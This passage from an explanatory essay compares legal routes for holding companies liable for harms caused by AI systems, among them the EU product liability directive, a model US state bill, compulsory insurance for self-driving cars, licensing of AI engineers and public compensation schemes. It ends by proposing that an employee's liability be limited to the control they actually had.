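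Making the operator liable is appealing because a company shouldn't be able to sell a service without a licence if a person would be prosecuted for doing the same. English law is less strict. The Taskforce thinks a company is generally liable for its chatbot's answers if it presents them as its own, but is less likely to be liable if it clearly labels them as AI-generated and unreviewed. A tribunal in British Columbia was stricter in 2024, when it made Air Canada compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot.

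Under the New York approach, a right answer is as unlicensed as a wrong one, so a cautious operator would block both. People who can't afford a lawyer or get an appointment would lose the most. A better rule might allow general information and hold the operator to the standard of a competent professional when the chatbot advises someone on their own case. Operators would then have a reason to improve the answers instead of blocking them.

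### Six ways of reaching the company

A patient who sues a software company for negligence has to show what the company did wrong, which is difficult when the company has all the evidence. Legislators and scholars have proposed several solutions.

| Route | Who pays the victim | What the victim has to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Manufacturer, including a software developer | A defect, the harm and a link between them | Applies from 9 December 2026 |
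| EU AI liability directive | Whoever was at fault | Fault and harm, with help on proving the link | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Model bill on the largest AI models | Developer, distributor or deployer | A defect, under the state's existing law | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Compulsory insurance (British rule for self-driving cars) | Insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | Enacted in 2018 |
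| Licensing AI engineers | Engineer or employer | Work below the professional standard | Proposed in 2025 |
| Public compensation scheme | Public authority, with manufacturers' money | Presumably only that the vehicle caused the harm | Proposed in 2026 |

The EU's product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a victim needn't prove that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. Htin says the court must also presume that the AI caused the harm if technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. No contract can exclude the maker's liability to the victim.

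The main objection is that the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost lawsuit or a refused loan. It is also unclear what counts as a defect in software that makes mistakes, but fewer than a person would. If software misses 5% of tumours and radiologists miss 10%, a court may not accept that each miss proves a defect. Britain remains further behind, because its strict liability rules generally cover AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission is to review those rules.

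The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI did, and order disclosure about high-risk systems. It could have helped people whose harm the product rules don't cover, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased system. Critics said it overlapped with the product rules while still making victims prove fault. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and dropped it, so those applicants now depend on 27 different national laws.

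*Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, is a template bill for US states. It treats the most powerful AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer couldn't argue that the model "acted on its own", and any contract that passed the developer's liability to another business would be void. This addresses the problem of the squeezed middle, and that of the small Vietnamese clinic that has to sign the supplier's standard terms.

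But the bill covers only general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and excludes narrow tools. The X-ray software would probably fall outside it, even though it could kill a patient. Developers also keep making models more capable with the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. Htin objects more broadly that strict liability works like a tax on innovation and could stifle open-source developers, who can't control what others do with their models. The bill partly addresses this by excusing developers whose models someone else has altered substantially and unforeseeably.

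*Compulsory insurance.* Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim of a self-driving car first, then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to wait years while experts argue about the software. Htin points out that insurers can also make companies safer. If a better sensor costs £200 a year and lowers the premium by £300, the company will buy it.

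Insurers need accident records to set such prices, but a new AI system has none. They may charge too much or exclude AI from the policy. Clyde & Co already advises insurers to review how their policy wordings deal with AI. A law that requires insurance should therefore specify what the policy must cover.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes that only licensed engineers be allowed to build commercial AI products. They would follow technical and ethical standards set by their profession and could lose their licence for breaking them. Sharma's example is the hundreds of AI tools for Covid-19 that appeared within months. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested them and judged none of them fit for patients, though hospitals were already using some. Lawsuits come after the damage, but an engineer who could lose a licence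 might have refused to release such a tool.

Licensing could leave engineers taking the blame for decisions they didn't control. Hundreds of people may work on one model, and the person who signs may not be the one who set the deadline. Sharma wants to move control over design from companies to engineers, and licensing would be fair only if that happened. At the least, a company should have to report each time it overrules an engineer's refusal, as with the manager in the proposed change to China's traffic law.

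*Shifting liability to public authorities.* Keiichi Ito's proposal, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026), starts from the German doctrine of "permitted risk", under which society accepts that cars will kill some people because everyone benefits from driving. Individual drivers have nevertheless borne nearly all the blame for deaths, which Ito thinks is untenable once they no longer make the decisions. Under the proposal, the authorities that approve and supervise the cars would be liable instead, and manufacturers would fund the compensation, on the model of schemes for nuclear accidents.

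The Tempe crash gives this proposal some support, since the NTSB counted Arizona's oversight among the contributing factors and the state faced no consequences for it. Victims would also always have someone able to pay them. But if every manufacturer pays the same contribution, careless ones gain at the expense of careful ones, and a regulator that has to pay for crashes may be slow to admit that it approved a dangerous car. Contributions based on each company's crash record would solve the first problem. For the second, a separate body would have to investigate the crashes.

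### Matching liability to control

Several of these sources support a version of the rule that a person's liability should not exceed the control they were given. Elish objects to blaming operators for what they couldn't control. Htin wants deployers to answer for putting people in roles that nobody could perform. The Taskforce expects developers to bear more liability as systems act with less human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The model bill would divide the loss according to each company's actual contribution. The Delft group's ordering, in which responsibility never exceeds authority or ability, applies the same idea to design.

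Under this rule, Vasquez would answer for failing to watch the road, but not for the lack of a second operator. An ordinary driver would be treated in roughly the same way. Uber's managers would answer for the rest.

The most serious objection is that companies can arrange for nobody to have much control. Suppose a taxi firm divides its operations equally among five contractors, and a court makes each liable for a fifth of a victim's losses. If two go bankrupt, the victim recovers only 60%, despite needing the same care whoever was in control. Companies would also have a reason not to test their systems for weaknesses, since a company can't easily be said to control a danger it doesn't know about.

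The objection is right about compensation and about companies, which choose how much control to keep. The EU directive meets it by letting the victim claim the full sum from any of the liable companies, which can then argue among themselves. It has much less force against a rule that protects individuals, because a safety driver or a junior doctor seldom decides how the work is divided. A drafter could limit the rule to them:

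> An employee is not liable for harm they lacked the time, information or authority to prevent, unless they caused that lack themselves. The company that assigned the task is liable to the victim for the whole loss, and must prove any control it says the employee had.

The exception for employees who cause their own lack of control covers someone who comes to work drunk or watches television at the wheel. The last part matters most in practice because the company holds the rotas, training records and logs, and an employee who has just lost their job usually has none of them.
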